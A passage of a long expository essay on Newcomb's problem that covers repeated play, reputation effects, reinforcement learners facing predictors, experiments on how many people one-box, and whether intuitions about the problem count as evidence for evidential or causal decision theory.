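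If a choice affects several later rounds, its discounted effects add up. Suppose the predictor picks one of her last ten choices at random and forecasts that she will repeat it. Each choice then changes the probability of a favourable forecast by 0.1 in each of the next ten rounds. If δ is 0.9, the discounted total is about 0.586, so under CDT she leaves any small prize below about $586,000. If the predictor picks from her whole record instead, each choice matters less as the record grows. After about 80 rounds, the total effect of one more choice falls below 0.1, so she starts taking a small prize of $100,000. She would keep leaving the usual $1,000 for about 9,000 rounds.

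### The last round

Now suppose the agent knows there are exactly ten rounds and values them all equally. The predictor fills the box in the first round. In each later round, it fills the box if and only if she one-boxed in the round before.

| Plan | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Take one box every time | $10,000,000 |
| Take one box nine times, then both | $10,001,000 |
| Take both boxes every time | $1,010,000 |

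CDT recommends the second plan, because her choice in the tenth round has no later forecast to affect. EDT recommends the same plan, because she remembers what she did in the ninth round and so knows what is in the last box. Her final choice gives her no new evidence about it.

A predictor that foresees the ending is harder to deal with. It can work out that a follower of CDT will take both boxes in the tenth round whatever she did earlier, so it leaves the tenth box empty. Her choice in the ninth round then has no effect on the tenth forecast, so she takes both boxes then too. The predictor also foresees this, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so she takes both boxes every time and ends up with $10,000.

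A follower of EDT does much better if this predictor works by simulating her reasoning. Her last choice is still evidence about the last forecast, so she one-boxes in the tenth round, and the backward reasoning never starts. With a 90% accurate predictor, her total for the ten rounds averages $9,000,000. Followers of CDT can reply, as in the single case, that in each round her box was already full or empty when she chose.

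The same kind of unravelling occurs in Reinhard Selten's chain store paradox of 1978, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course. A chain of shops faces a series of possible rivals in turn. Fighting a rival that enters the market costs the chain money but might deter the next one. In the last round there is nobody left to deter, so the chain does not fight. By backward reasoning, it never fights, and every rival enters. But suppose there are 1,000 rivals and the chain has fought all of the first 100. Wolitzky asks what the next rival should do, now that the backward reasoning has been wrong 100 times. A predictor who has watched someone one-box 100 times would face the same question.

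In 1982 David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proposed an answer. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is a "tough" type that always fights. A chain that isn't tough then has a reason to fight, because giving in would reveal that it isn't tough. Rivals stay out until the last few rounds, and the number of those rounds doesn't depend on the length of the series. Players in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma likewise cooperate until near the end if each thinks the other might be committed to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

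The same reasoning applies to the boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability above 50%. It starts with a 99% probability that the agent follows CDT and a 1% probability that she is a committed one-boxer, who will take one box every time. If she ever takes both boxes, she reveals that she follows CDT, and the predictor leaves the box empty in every later round.

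In the last round, the predictor fills the box only if it is more than 50% confident that she is committed. With two rounds left, it needs only 25% confidence, because it allows for the chance that a follower of CDT will one-box to protect her reputation. The threshold halves with each additional round left, to 12.5% with three left and 0.8% with seven. That is below the 1% confidence the predictor started with, so the box is full in all the earlier rounds. In a series of 100 rounds, a follower of CDT one-boxes for the first 93 and then becomes increasingly likely to take both boxes. In a series of 1,000 rounds, she one-boxes for the first 993.

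So a predictor that can foresee the ending removes the incentive to one-box if it is also certain that the agent follows CDT, but it may not otherwise. No finite record of one-boxing could justify that certainty.

### One play or many

Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, argued that two-boxers are right if the agent plays once and one-boxers are right if she plays an indefinite number of times. He started from Lewis's claim that Newcomb's problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which one-boxing corresponds to cooperating. In game theory, defecting is rational in a single prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating can be rational if the players will go on meeting indefinitely. R. A. Sorensen had already compared the iterated versions of the two problems in a 1985 article.

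In his view, Nozick's description doesn't specify which of these games the agent is playing. Causal decision theorists are right about the single game and one-boxers are right about the repeated one, so each answer looks plausible to readers who assume the game it fits.

The ambiguity has some basis, since a predictor with a long record must have played many times. But the record is about other people, and the agent plays only once. An evidentialist who accepts this still one-boxes, because her argument depends on the correlation between her choice and the forecast, not on any later round. Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis may describe some people who one-box, but it is not an objection to the evidentialist's argument about the single game.

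Schmidt-Petri also thought that the symmetry of the prisoner's dilemma explains the predictor's success. Both players want to maximise their payoffs and face the same incentives, so they behave alike, and the forecast matches the choice without supernatural powers. This would explain high overall accuracy but not a high hit-rate difference, which requires people to choose differently from one another and the predictor to tell them apart.

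In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) argued that the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma holds for only some versions. In those versions, both the agent and the predictor prefer a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two. Nozick did not specify what the predictor wants. If it only wants to be right, it is indifferent between these outcomes. It also has no dominant option, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, because its best forecast depends on what the agent will do.

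However, repetition can support one-boxing even with a predictor whose only goal is accuracy. Suppose it expects one-boxing as long as she has never taken both boxes, and expects two-boxing forever after she has. If she takes both boxes now, she gains s once and finds the opaque box empty in every later round. One-boxing is better for her whenever δ is above s/L. With the usual prizes, this means she has to value the next round at more than a thousandth of this one. If she keeps one-boxing, the predictor is right in every round, so it has no reason to change its forecasts.

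The more serious difficulty is that indefinite repetition supports many other patterns of play. Suppose the predictor always expects two-boxing, whatever she has done, and she always takes both boxes. One-boxing would cost her $1,000 and change no forecast, and the predictor is again right every time. Each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, so this pattern is also a Nash equilibrium.

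Manea's slides *Reputation* state a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem, for a patient player who faces a series of opponents interested only in the current round. Applied to the boxes, it implies that almost any average payoff between $1,000 and $1,000,000 per round can result from some equilibrium. Repetition can therefore make one-boxing the best causal choice, but whether it does depends on how the predictor responds to the record. Schmidt-Petri's advice for the repeated game holds only when e is high enough.

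Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, had offered an explanation of one-boxing that does not depend on repeated play. Hurley argued that cooperation is attractive in a prisoner's dilemma because the players together have the causal power to bring about an outcome they agree on. One-boxers may be assuming that they and the predictor have a similar power, an assumption Hurley called natural but unwarranted in Newcomb's problem. If Hurley is right, people could be drawn to one-boxing even when they know they will play only once, which counts against Schmidt-Petri's diagnosis.

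### What a reputation guarantees

Having many equilibria is less of a problem if predictors are slightly unsure what kind of agent they face. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all the earlier play. The player's "Stackelberg strategy" is the pure strategy she would most like to commit to, which for the boxes is one-boxing. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if opponents give any positive probability to her always playing this strategy, her payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound. As she becomes more patient, this bound approaches what she would get if she could commit herself openly.

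Wolitzky's proof counts how often the opponents can be surprised. Suppose a new predictor in each round fills the box if it thinks one-boxing is more likely than not, and the first predictor gives a 1% probability to her being a committed one-boxer. She decides to one-box every time. A predictor that leaves the box empty thinks she is at most 50% likely to one-box, whereas a committed one-boxer would be certain to. By Bayes' rule, seeing her one-box then at least doubles the next predictor's confidence that she is committed. Starting from 1%, that confidence can double at most six times without exceeding 100%, so she finds at most six empty boxes, however long she plays.

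In the worst case for her, these are the first six rounds. Her average discounted payoff per round is then about $941,000 if δ is 0.99 and about $531,000 if δ is 0.9. An equilibrium in which everyone expects two-boxing forever is no longer possible for a patient agent, because she could change that expectation by one-boxing a few times.

The theorem gives only a lower limit on her payoff, so she might do better by sometimes taking both boxes than by one-boxing in every round. Wolitzky describes a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for opponents who see only noisy signals of past choices. Once they trust her, they attribute an occasional bad signal to chance, so she can exploit them now and then. Over a long enough time, she loses her reputation by doing so. If opponents have short memories, she may instead repeatedly build up trust and then exploit it.

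The guarantee can also fail if the opponent is long-lived and plans ahead. Such an opponent may suspect that the player will behave differently as soon as it starts to trust her. Her past behaviour cannot rule this out, because the opponent has never trusted her. This problem does not arise with predictors whose only goal is to be right in the current round.

### Learners that repeat what has paid

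An agent could also come to one-box without knowing anything about predictors, by repeating what has paid well. Psychologists call this the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018) argued in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that a learner who follows it in a series of Newcomb problems ends up behaving as EDT recommends.

Suppose the learner keeps separate averages of the rewards that followed one-boxing and two-boxing, and usually takes the act with the higher average. If the predictor's accuracy stays the same, each average approaches the evidential value of the act, so the learner comes to one-box whenever h is above s/L. The learner doesn't use any information about whether its act caused the reward, so it would do the same if the act were only a sign of a full box.

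What a learner learns also depends on whose rewards she averages. The predictor described earlier expects graduates to one-box and everyone else to two-box. A learner who looks at other people's results finds that one-boxers are richer on average, so she one-boxes. If she uses only her own results, she finds that her box is always full or always empty, because her education stays the same. Taking both boxes always gets her the small prize as well, so she learns to two-box. Both learners do what has worked well in the past, but only the first treats people with different educations as facing the same problem.

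### Predictors that read the policy

Oesterheld's argument works only if the forecast correlates with the individual act. Machines that learn by trial and error often choose at random according to a policy, a set of probabilities that they adjust as they learn. A predictor who has read the program might know that the learner will one-box with probability 0.7, but not whether it will do so this time.

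Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that face predictors of this kind. In their version of the boxes, the small prize is 5 and the large prize is 10. If the learner one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, whichever act it then performs. The average rewards are:

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Rounds in which it one-boxes | 10p |
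| Rounds in which it two-boxes | 10p + 5 |
| All rounds | 5 + 5p |

The last row is highest when p is 1, so the best policy is to one-box every time. But at any fixed p, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that compares the first two rows therefore shifts towards two-boxing. As it does, the box is full less often, and the learner's average payoff falls from 10 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the learner takes has the highest expected reward given that it follows the policy. The proof assumes that in the long run the learner almost always takes the act it estimates to be best, and that its estimates become accurate. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here because the learner's policy screens off its act from the forecast, just as a decision already made does in Jeffrey's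 version of ratifiability.

A learner that stops experimenting early can escape this result. If it one-boxes every time from then on, it keeps getting 10, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing would yield more.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if Death can read the policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. A learner that nearly always takes whichever act looks better cannot keep to that mixture, so it keeps switching which city it favours.

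The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. Bell and colleagues also tested a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and it is the only ratifiable one. In their simulations, learners reliably found this policy if they became less random slowly enough. Newcomb's problem is difficult for these learners because its best policy is not ratifiable.

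While the policy is still changing, past averages can favour one-boxing even with this predictor. Suppose a learner one-boxes in 90 of its first 100 rounds and in 10 of the next 100:

| | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 rounds | 9 | 14 |
| Next 100 rounds | 1 | 6 |
| All 200 rounds | 8.2 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing pays 5 more in each half, but one-boxing has the higher overall average because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. A learner that uses all 200 rounds would now return to one-boxing. But if it ever settles on a single policy, the results from that policy eventually outweigh the older ones, and two-boxing always does better in those results.

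The paper's practical example is a self-driving car. Engineers could have it choose at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and they might find that careful days bring far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if they then made these cars always careful, other drivers might learn this and start to cut in front of them, as some reportedly do already. The experiment would miss this effect because other drivers would not know which kind of day it was.

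### Predictors that read past acts

A predictor that copies the learner's previous act is easy to confuse with one that reads its policy. If the learner one-boxes at random with the same probability p in every round, its previous act was one-boxing with probability p. The copying predictor therefore fills the box with probability p whatever the learner does now, just as the policy-reading predictor does. A learner that credits each reward only to the act in the same round cannot tell the two predictors apart, and it learns to two-box against both.

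The difference appears when the learner remembers its last act and takes the next round's reward into account. It can then find out that full boxes follow one-boxing against the copying predictor. With the prizes of 5 and 10, one-boxing gives up 5 now and brings 10 in the next round, so the learner learns to one-box if δ is above 0.5, which is the condition for CDT with an e of 1. Remembering the last act does not help against a predictor that reads the current policy, because a single act leaves the policy unchanged and so does not affect the next forecast.

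| What the forecast tracks | Learner that counts only this round's reward | Learner that also counts later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The current act | One-boxes if h is above s/L | One-boxes if h is above s/L |
| The previous act | Two-boxes | One-boxes if δ is above s/L |
| The current policy | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

Bell and colleagues note that a predictor that forecasts the current act with a fixed accuracy presents an ordinary learning problem. This setup requires that the learner cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. For computer programs, they consider it more realistic that the predictor reads the policy, meaning the probability of each act, because someone with the source code can work out those probabilities more easily than the outcome of each random draw.

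### Comparing whole policies

A learner can do well against a policy-reading predictor if it assigns values to policies instead of acts. It could one-box for 100 rounds, two-box for the next 100 and compare the average payoffs. With Bell and colleagues' prizes, it would average 10 in the first block and 5 in the second, so it would choose to one-box.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an agent that compares policies by calculation. "Infra-Bayesian" agents allow for uncertainty to which they cannot assign probabilities, and choose the policy with the best expected result in the worst case they consider possible. In this experiment the small prize was 1 and the large prize 10. The predictor read the agent's probability p of one-boxing and had an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It expected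 one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At an accuracy of 0.8, always one-boxing yields 10 × 0.8 = 8 on average, while always two-boxing yields 10 × 0.2 + 1 = 3. The two policies yield the same average at an accuracy of 0.55, the same threshold as for EDT in a single game with these prizes. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

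But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it only had to calculate which policy was best rather than learn it from experience. Its worst-case reasoning made no difference because nothing about the set-up was uncertain, and any agent that calculated the expected value of each policy would have chosen the same one.

Aryal and colleagues contrast the result with CDT, which recommends two-boxing, and with EDT, which they say reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. Their test does not distinguish between these explanations. A follower of EDT would have made the same choices as the agent, both above and below the threshold. The program also computed the forecast from the policy the agent had just selected, so that selection affected what was in the box. A follower of CDT who knew this and was choosing a policy instead of an act would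 have one-boxed at the same accuracies.

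## What people choose in Newcomb experiments and surveys

Nozick remarked that people divide about evenly over Newcomb's problem. In later surveys and experiments, the share of people choosing one box has ranged from a third to nearly nine tenths. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* collects the older results and adds two experiments. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people real money.

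| People | How they met the problem | One-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| 652 readers of *Scientific American*, 1974 | Article by Martin Gardner with an argument for each side | 74% |
| 19 participants, MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | Controlled study that may have left room for backward causation | 89% |
| 40 participants, Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | Computer program that had supposedly analysed their earlier choices | 65% |
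| Philosophers, Bourget and Chalmers, 2020 | Survey question that allowed other answers | 31% |
| 99 online participants | Imaginary game-show machine, method unstated | 85% |
| 92 online participants | Same machine, which gathers information beforehand | 34% |
| 401 online participants, Naito and Shirado | "AI system" with no stated record, prizes of $1 and $3 | 43% |

Gardner's readers chose to write in, so they were not a random sample. About 31% of the philosophers favoured one box, about 40% favoured two, and the rest took neither side, so one-boxers made up 44% of those who took a side.

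The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* breaks down an earlier survey of philosophers and compares it with a 2012 survey of the site's own readers:

| Group | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 198 | 292 | 40% |
| Specialists in decision theory | 8 | 19 | 30% |
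| LessWrong readers | 726 | 78 | 90% |

Studying decision theory may persuade people to take both boxes, or people who already favour two-boxing may be more likely to become specialists. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it included only 31 specialists. LessWrong readers had mostly seen posts that argued for one-boxing or assumed it, which may explain much of their near-unanimity.

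### A prediction from earlier choices

*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, reports an experiment designed to rule out the idea that a choice could influence an earlier prediction. Forty participants answered dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas. The experimenters then told them that a program from MIT had used those answers to predict their next choice. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or nothing. Participants read that 92% of one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of two-boxers. These figures give an h of 0.75 and a payoff ratio of 0.08, so EDT clearly recommends one-boxing. Of the 40 participants, 26 one-boxed.

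The program did not exist. Neal adds that the points were worth only about a dollar, and that participants probably spent little time on the choice. Arif Ahmed suspected that participants thought the program worked by detecting their initial inclinations. They could have noticed those inclinations themselves, and EDT would then have recommended taking both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think participants believed the program worked this way.

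A real program might have predicted the choices with some success. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have identified 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers, an h of 0.41. The true figure is probably lower, because they chose the rule to fit the same 40 people. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports 73% accuracy using participants' mouse movements.

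### Two experiments with opposite majorities

In both experiments in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, participants imagined that a game-show host offered them $1,000, which they could take or refuse. Before the show, a machine had predicted their choice. If it had predicted that they would refuse, $1 million was already in their bank account. The machine had made two million predictions without error. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing.

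| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment platform | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| How the machine predicts | Not stated | It collects information about people before the show |
| Questions to check understanding of the prizes | Two, about correct predictions | Four, meant to cover wrong predictions too |
| People recruited | 343 | 320 |
| People excluded | 244 | 228 |
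| One-boxers | 84 of 99 (85%) | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Two-boxers | 15 of 99 (15%) | 61 of 92 (66%) |

The sentence about collecting information was meant to discourage participants from thinking that the machine could see the future. The extra questions asked how much they would receive if the machine was wrong. Someone who hears that a machine is always right may consider only two outcomes, $1 million for refusing the $1,000 and $1,000 for taking it. A question about a wrong prediction reminds her that the million either is or isn't already in her account, and that taking the $1,000 adds to whatever is there.

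All three things changed at once, so the results cannot show which mattered. The experimenters think it was mainly the extra questions, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained how their program worked and still found a majority of one-boxers. But Shafir and Tversky's study took place decades earlier, with different people and much smaller prizes. A better test would change one feature at a time and randomly assign people from the same platform to each version.

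The extra questions may also have changed who remained in the sample. The experimenters excluded anyone who failed an attention check or gave a wrong answer about the machine or an unrelated story. A person who thought a wrong prediction was impossible could pass the first experiment's questions but might fail the second's. If such people usually one-box, excluding them would lower the share of one-boxers even if the questions changed nobody's choice.

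Both experiments excluded about 71% of the people recruited. Depending on how those people would have chosen, the share of one-boxers among everyone recruited could range from 24% to 96% in the first experiment and from 10% to 81% in the second. Excluding people who misunderstood the problem is reasonable, but the results then describe only the minority who passed every check.

The published list of four questions also contains a duplicate. Two questions cover taking the $1,000 when the machine predicted a refusal, which yields $1,001,000, and none covers taking it when the machine predicted that the participant would, which yields only $1,000. Unless this is a misprint, the questions emphasised the outcome that makes two-boxing most attractive and omitted the one that makes it least attractive.

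### What two-boxers would prefer to learn

Causal decision theorists often say that a two-boxer can wish she were a one-boxer. James Joyce argued in 1999 that learning she had refused the $1,000 would be good news, because people who refuse it are usually rich, but that she should still take it, because refusing would not make her rich. He used this conflict between valuing an act as news and valuing it for its effects to explain why people feel torn over Newcomb's problem.

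To see whether other people draw this distinction, the experimenters asked participants to imagine waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen. They then asked which choice the participants would prefer to learn they had made.

| | Prefer to learn they took the $1,000 | Prefer to learn they refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-boxers, first experiment | 9 | 6 |
| One-boxers, first experiment | 8 | 76 |
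| Two-boxers, second experiment | 56 | 5 |
| One-boxers, second experiment | 1 | 30 |

Of the 76 two-boxers, 65 preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000, although, given the machine's record, this almost certainly meant missing the million. If those 65 felt torn, it was probably not because they wanted to learn that they had refused the money. Joyce's account may still describe philosophers who have studied the problem.

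However, participants had just made their choice, and may have thought they were being asked whether they stood by it. Some two-boxers may also have doubted that the machine's record applied to them. If they thought h was below 0.001, EDT also recommended taking the $1,000. Neither experiment asked participants how accurate they thought the machine was, so we can't tell how many two-boxers were rejecting evidential reasoning.

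The experimenters also tested whether two-boxers care less about the past in general. Many people would rather have a pain in the past than in the future, even if nothing else differs. This preference was about equally common among two-boxers and one-boxers, though two-boxers might be expected to have it more often because they treat the earlier prediction as over. In the first experiment, 40% of two-boxers and 36% of one-boxers had the preference. In the second, the figures were 38% and 42%.

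### Real money and an AI predictor

Naito and Shirado let participants take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one. The transparent box held $1, and the opaque box held $3 or nothing. Some participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that nothing they did could now change the contents. They were not told how accurate the system was. For the others, a random device determined the contents.

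| | Random device | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 26% one-boxed | 41% one-boxed |
| Second study, no earlier contact with the system | 15% | 45% |
| Second study, after contact with the system | 15% | 42% |

In the last row, participants in the AI group first chatted with a chatbot about an expensive purchase, luck and risk. At the end of the chat, the chatbot told them it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference.

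With the random device, neither EDT nor CDT gives participants a reason to leave the dollar, yet 15–26% left it. Compared with the random device, the AI raised the share of one-boxers by 15 to 30 percentage points. Other experiments probably also included careless or confused one-boxers, but they had no such control group to show how many.

With these prizes the payoff ratio is 1/3, so under EDT a participant should one-box only if she thinks the AI is more than 67% accurate. In the second study, participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. An EDT agent with that belief would take both boxes. Some participants gave higher estimates, but one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the AI was, so most of the difference in their choices must have come from something else.

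Naito and Shirado suggest that people one-boxed because of "internal coherence", meaning how strongly a person expects her final choice to match the one she had anticipated making. Their model, in which people mix causal and evidential reasoning to different degrees, fitted the choices better than a purely causal model but only slightly better than a purely evidential one. They inferred coherence from the choices instead of measuring it separately, so the model does not show that coherence caused people to one-box.

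In three of six representative comments, one-boxers instead said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. One participant thought the AI would see her as risk-averse, so she took only the opaque box. But if the AI expected her to take both boxes, the opaque box was empty, and she should have taken the dollar under either theory. One-boxers who reason this way are not following EDT.

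Participants who knew more about AI or were more willing to take risks were more likely to one-box. Beliefs about free will made no detectable difference. The effect also occurred with human predictors. In a third study, 303 people considered hypothetical cases, such as a job applicant deciding whether to attend an interview at a second company. The first company has already decided whether to hire her, based on a prediction of whether she will go. Participants made the choice corresponding to one-boxing in 27% of cases with an AI predictor, 37% with a human expert and 11% with no prediction.

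In a fourth study, people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so the opaque box was always empty, and the share who one-boxed fell from about half to 31%. The share stayed roughly stable among those for whom the AI always predicted one-boxing and the box was always full. Participants did not know that the predictions were fixed, so in the earlier rounds they could have one-boxed to try to influence later predictions. That reason no longer applied in the fifth round, but one-boxing was still twice as common as with the random device in the second study.

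### Explanations of one-boxing

Some one-boxers may suspect that their choice can affect what is already in the box. The philosopher Dilip Ninan argued in 2014 that even a small suspicion is enough for CDT to recommend one-boxing. If an agent believes to degree c that her choice determines the contents, one-boxing adds c × L to the value she expects to cause but gives up s, so CDT recommends it when c is above s/L. This threshold is 0.1% with the usual prizes, 8% with Shafir and Tversky's points, and 33% with Naito and Shirado's dollars.

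A slight suspicion of backward causation could therefore explain why people one-box for a hypothetical million, but not why they do so for $3. For $3, they would have to think there was a one-in-three chance that their choice determines the contents, and few people are likely to think that just after reading that the contents cannot change.

Shafir and Tversky proposed that people act as if they could influence what is in the box while knowing that they can't, which they called "quasi-magical thinking". In their prisoner's dilemmas, some people cooperated when they did not know their partner's choice but defected once they knew it, whichever choice it was. EDT can recommend the same behaviour, because a person's own choice is no longer evidence about their partner's once they know what the partner chose. This pattern therefore doesn't show whether people were thinking quasi-magically or treating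 their choice as evidence.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* suggests instead that people use a rule of thumb that treats any very strong correlation as causal. Thinking about wrong predictions would weaken the rule's influence, which would explain why most people two-boxed in the second experiment. But the rule does not explain why people one-boxed for $3, since on average they thought the AI was only moderately better than chance.

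### Choosing for the sake of good news

Ninan also argued that one-boxers are not simply reasoning evidentially, because people do not have the same intuition about medical cases with the same structure, such as the smoking lesion. But people may behave differently when the diagnosis is their own. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 students to keep a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, as Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) describe in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the students learned about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and affects how well people tolerate cold after exercise. Some heard that a bad heart increases tolerance, and others that it reduces it. On the second trial, most students' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart.

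Changing how long they kept an arm in the water could not improve their hearts, so the students seem to have acted for the sake of the diagnosis. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain this by adding "diagnostic utility" to the ordinary value of an act:

total value of x = u(x) + λ × Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x).

Here θ is a hidden trait such as the condition of one's heart, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that trait, and λ is the weight of that feeling. The model uses the same conditional probability as EDT, but applies it to how a person would feel about the news. A follower of CDT can also want that feeling, and her act causes it. The experiment therefore shows that people care about good news, but not that they calculate expected value as EDT prescribes.

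People may also need to avoid noticing that they are acting to get a good result. Someone who knows she kept her arm in the water for this purpose has no reason to find the result reassuring. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010) distinguishes seeing one's own act as an intervention from seeing it as an observation about oneself. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as fast as they could after hearing that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. They deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, which made it easier to treat their speed as something they had observed rather than chosen. A choice between boxes is much harder to treat this way, so this kind of self-deception is unlikely to explain much one-boxing.

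In Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment, 315 students read one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. A student's vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but under only one was it a sign that like-minded people would vote too. More students said they would vote after reading that theory. Voting is a deliberate act, so vagueness is not needed to explain the difference. The students might have treated their vote as evidence about other voters, as EDT recommends, or felt that their voting could get the others to vote.

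## How much evidence intuitions about Newcomb's problem provide

Many people find one of the two choices obviously right. Philosophers often treat such reactions as evidence for or against a theory, according to whether it recommends the choice that seems right. Whether a reaction should count as evidence depends on what produced it.

### A test for intuitions

An intuition supports a theory only so far as people would be more likely to have it if the theory were true than if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

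odds after = odds before × P(intuition | theory true) / P(intuition | theory false).

Suppose an agent thinks EDT and CDT are equally likely to be right. She also thinks that one-boxing had a 70% chance of seeming right to her if EDT is correct and a 30% chance if CDT is. She then notices that one-boxing does seem right to her. The likelihood ratio is 7/3, so her confidence in EDT rises from 50% to 70%.

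Now suppose she learns that she has a habit that gave one-boxing a 70% chance of seeming right to her, whichever theory is correct. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her confidence goes back to 50%. This is a debunking argument, because the habit was equally likely to produce the intuition either way. It removes the intuition's support for EDT but isn't evidence against EDT.

In practice she would be unsure what caused her reaction. If she is 75% confident that the habit explains it, the chance of that reaction given CDT is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. The ratio is then 0.7/0.6, and her resulting confidence in EDT is about 54%.

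### One-boxing as a social habit

For most of human history, people lived among others who remembered their behaviour and judged their character. Someone who took every small gain that looked safe would often have lost more later. A habit of leaving such gains alone might make one-boxing attractive even to someone who knows she will play only once. Schmidt-Petri thought instead that one-boxers take the game to be a repeated one.

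In *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) simulated how a similar habit could evolve. In each generation, 500 agents paired up at random for a prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs played one round and others many. Each agent saw an unreliable cue about which kind of game it was in and used Bayes' rule to judge which was more likely. It then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. Agents inherited a probability of cooperating when they believed the game was one-shot, and this probability started near zero.

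In the main examples, half the games were one-shot, and cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 3. After 10,000 generations the results were:

| How often a one-shot belief was wrong | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation despite the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

If the partner plays tit-for-tat, defecting in a repeated game loses much more than cooperating in a one-shot game. Cooperating in a one-shot game loses 1 point. Defecting throughout a ten-round game brings 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, while cooperating throughout brings 10 × 2 = 20, so defecting loses 17. Cooperating is therefore better on average if the chance of a ten-round game is above 1/18, or about 6%. With five rounds, the chance has to be above 1/8.

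In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but how much evidence they needed before treating a game as one-shot could evolve. They came to cooperate in about 60% of games that really were one-shot and to defect in only 1% of repeated ones.

A follower of CDT who saw a 16% chance of further rounds would cooperate too, because cooperating would cause her partner to cooperate later. In this model, the habit of cooperating evolves because of its effects, whether or not EDT is the right theory of rational choice. If this habit makes one-boxing attractive, the intuition is equally likely whether or not EDT is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it provides no evidence for either theory.

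Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, objects that Delton and colleagues allowed only two strategies. Other strategies can invade tit-for-tat. For example, a more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, can spread and then lose to one that opens with a defection. Zefferman reran the model with more strategies and found that one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. Zefferman instead proposes that people evolved to learn the norms of their own group, because repeated play can settle into many different patterns. Learned norms could also produce an intuition whichever decision theory is true, but we would then expect one-boxing to vary more between communities.

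Adam Bear and David Rand published another model in 2016, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand 2017) restates and extends it. Two agents meet in a game with future consequences with probability p, and in a one-shot dilemma otherwise. In the first game, cooperating is the better choice if the partner cooperates. An agent's intuitive response is the same in both games. An agent that deliberates learns which game it is in, but its payoff falls by an amount that varies randomly from one meeting to the next. Agents inherit their intuitive response, their responses after deliberation and the largest reduction in payoff they will accept to deliberate.

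Only two strategies can be stable. "Intuitive defectors" always defect and never deliberate. "Dual-process cooperators" cooperate by intuition but defect if they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot. Let cooperating cost c and give the partner b. Among dual-process cooperators, cooperating without deliberation gains b − c in a share p of meetings and loses c in the rest, so it pays when

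p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, or p > c/b.

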